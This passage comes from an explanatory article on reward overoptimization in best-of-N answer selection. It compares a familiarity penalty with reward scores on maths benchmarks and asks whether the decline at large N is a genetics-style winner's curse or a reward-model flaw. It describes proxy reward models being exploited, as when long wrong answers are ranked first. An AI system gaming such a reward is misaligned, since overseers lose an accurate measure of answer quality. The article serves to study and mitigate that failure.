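3. For a new answer, they measure the network's squared prediction error, which tends to be large when the answer is unlike the ones in training.
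4. They subtract a multiple of that error from the reward score and choose the answer with the highest result.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512. The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Problems | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
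| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with the penalty improved steadily as N grew, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

The most surprising results are in the column for the penalty alone, which means picking the most familiar answer regardless of its reward score. This beat the reward model on all three sets of problems. On the two harder sets, it also beat the combination, so adding the reward score to the penalty made the results worse there.

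On a question about three people's laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer halved the wrong person's amount and ignored an instruction about how to present the final number. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that the penalty favours answers in the required format, so part of the gain may come from better presentation rather than better mathematics.

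The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not how wrong its score may be, so it isn't a standard error in the geneticist's sense. Making the small network more accurate did not improve the penalty. One larger version halved the prediction error, but peak accuracy fell from 82.7% to 80.3%. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that predicts too well also predicts unusual answers well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. When they used a random network as the prediction target in place of the reward model's internal representation, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their own method.

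Their mathematical analysis covers only the simple case, where answers are normally distributed and the reward score is the true quality plus a contribution from irrelevant features. Best-of-N keeps improving with N in that model, as it does in the normal example. They prove that a penalty which detects the irrelevant features does better still, because its shortfall from the best available answer stays below a fixed limit as N grows. The analysis supports the penalty but doesn't explain the fall they measured.

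Yu and colleagues describe a more cautious rule, proposed by Huang and colleagues (2025), that limits how far the selected answers as a group may depart from what the language model usually writes. Performance then doesn't fall as N grows, provided the reward model is accurate on typical answers. But the rule usually fails to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N, because it restricts unusual good answers as much as unusual bad ones. Block worked on both papers, so this criticism comes partly from one of the rule's inventors.

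### The same curse or a different failure?

Khalaf and colleagues call both the inflated score and the eventual fall in quality the winner's curse. The argument for this is that selection causes both. The reward model may be accurate on average, and its errors do little harm until someone picks the highest of many scores. The faulty reward model above also shows that independent errors are enough to cause the fall if a few of them are large.

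Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide some support from experiments. They compare training against a reward model to choosing among independent normal variables with the help of noisy comparisons. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. K is the amount of selection, which for best-of-N is the d² of Gao and colleagues' formula. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. It grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by less than 40%.

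To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller ones on its preferences. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest true quality at any N. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Results for the larger reward models favoured the square root.

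The theory doesn't predict the fall. It shows what is achievable with an ideal reward score, which is the average true quality of an answer given all the comparisons. Selection doesn't bias such a score, just as it doesn't bias a Bayesian estimate from the correct prior, so more selection eventually stops helping but never hurts. The experiment also leaves out the fall, because it uses the peak for each reward model. The true scores weren't normally distributed either. For all four questions that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

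Those who see a different failure from the winner's curse emphasize the source of the errors. Gao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Such errors aren't chance in the geneticist's sense. Testing new subjects removes a marker's chance error, but a reward model that has learned to reward length will overrate the same long answers every time. Training it on more comparisons of the same kind may not help either, if they include few answers as long as those selected.

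Bastani and colleagues use "winner's curse" for errors of this kind, so the disagreement is partly about words, but the remedy depends on where the errors come from. Shrinkage corrects the score, and drawing more answers is safe, if the errors are chance errors of known size. But if they come from a flaw in the reward model, shrinkage based on the usual noise does not correct the worst errors, and drawing more answers can do harm.

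The evidence favours treating them as two problems. The gap between score and quality at small N is the winner's curse that geneticists know, and their arithmetic describes it well. The fall at large N requires errors that normal noise can't produce, and on BigBench-Hard the errors probably favoured wrong answers. Genome scans can fail in a similar way, for example when an uncorrected difference in ancestry between people with and without a disease makes a marker look important in every sample collected the same way. A winner's curse correction doesn't remove that error, and geneticists look for it by repeating the study in a population where the difference is absent.
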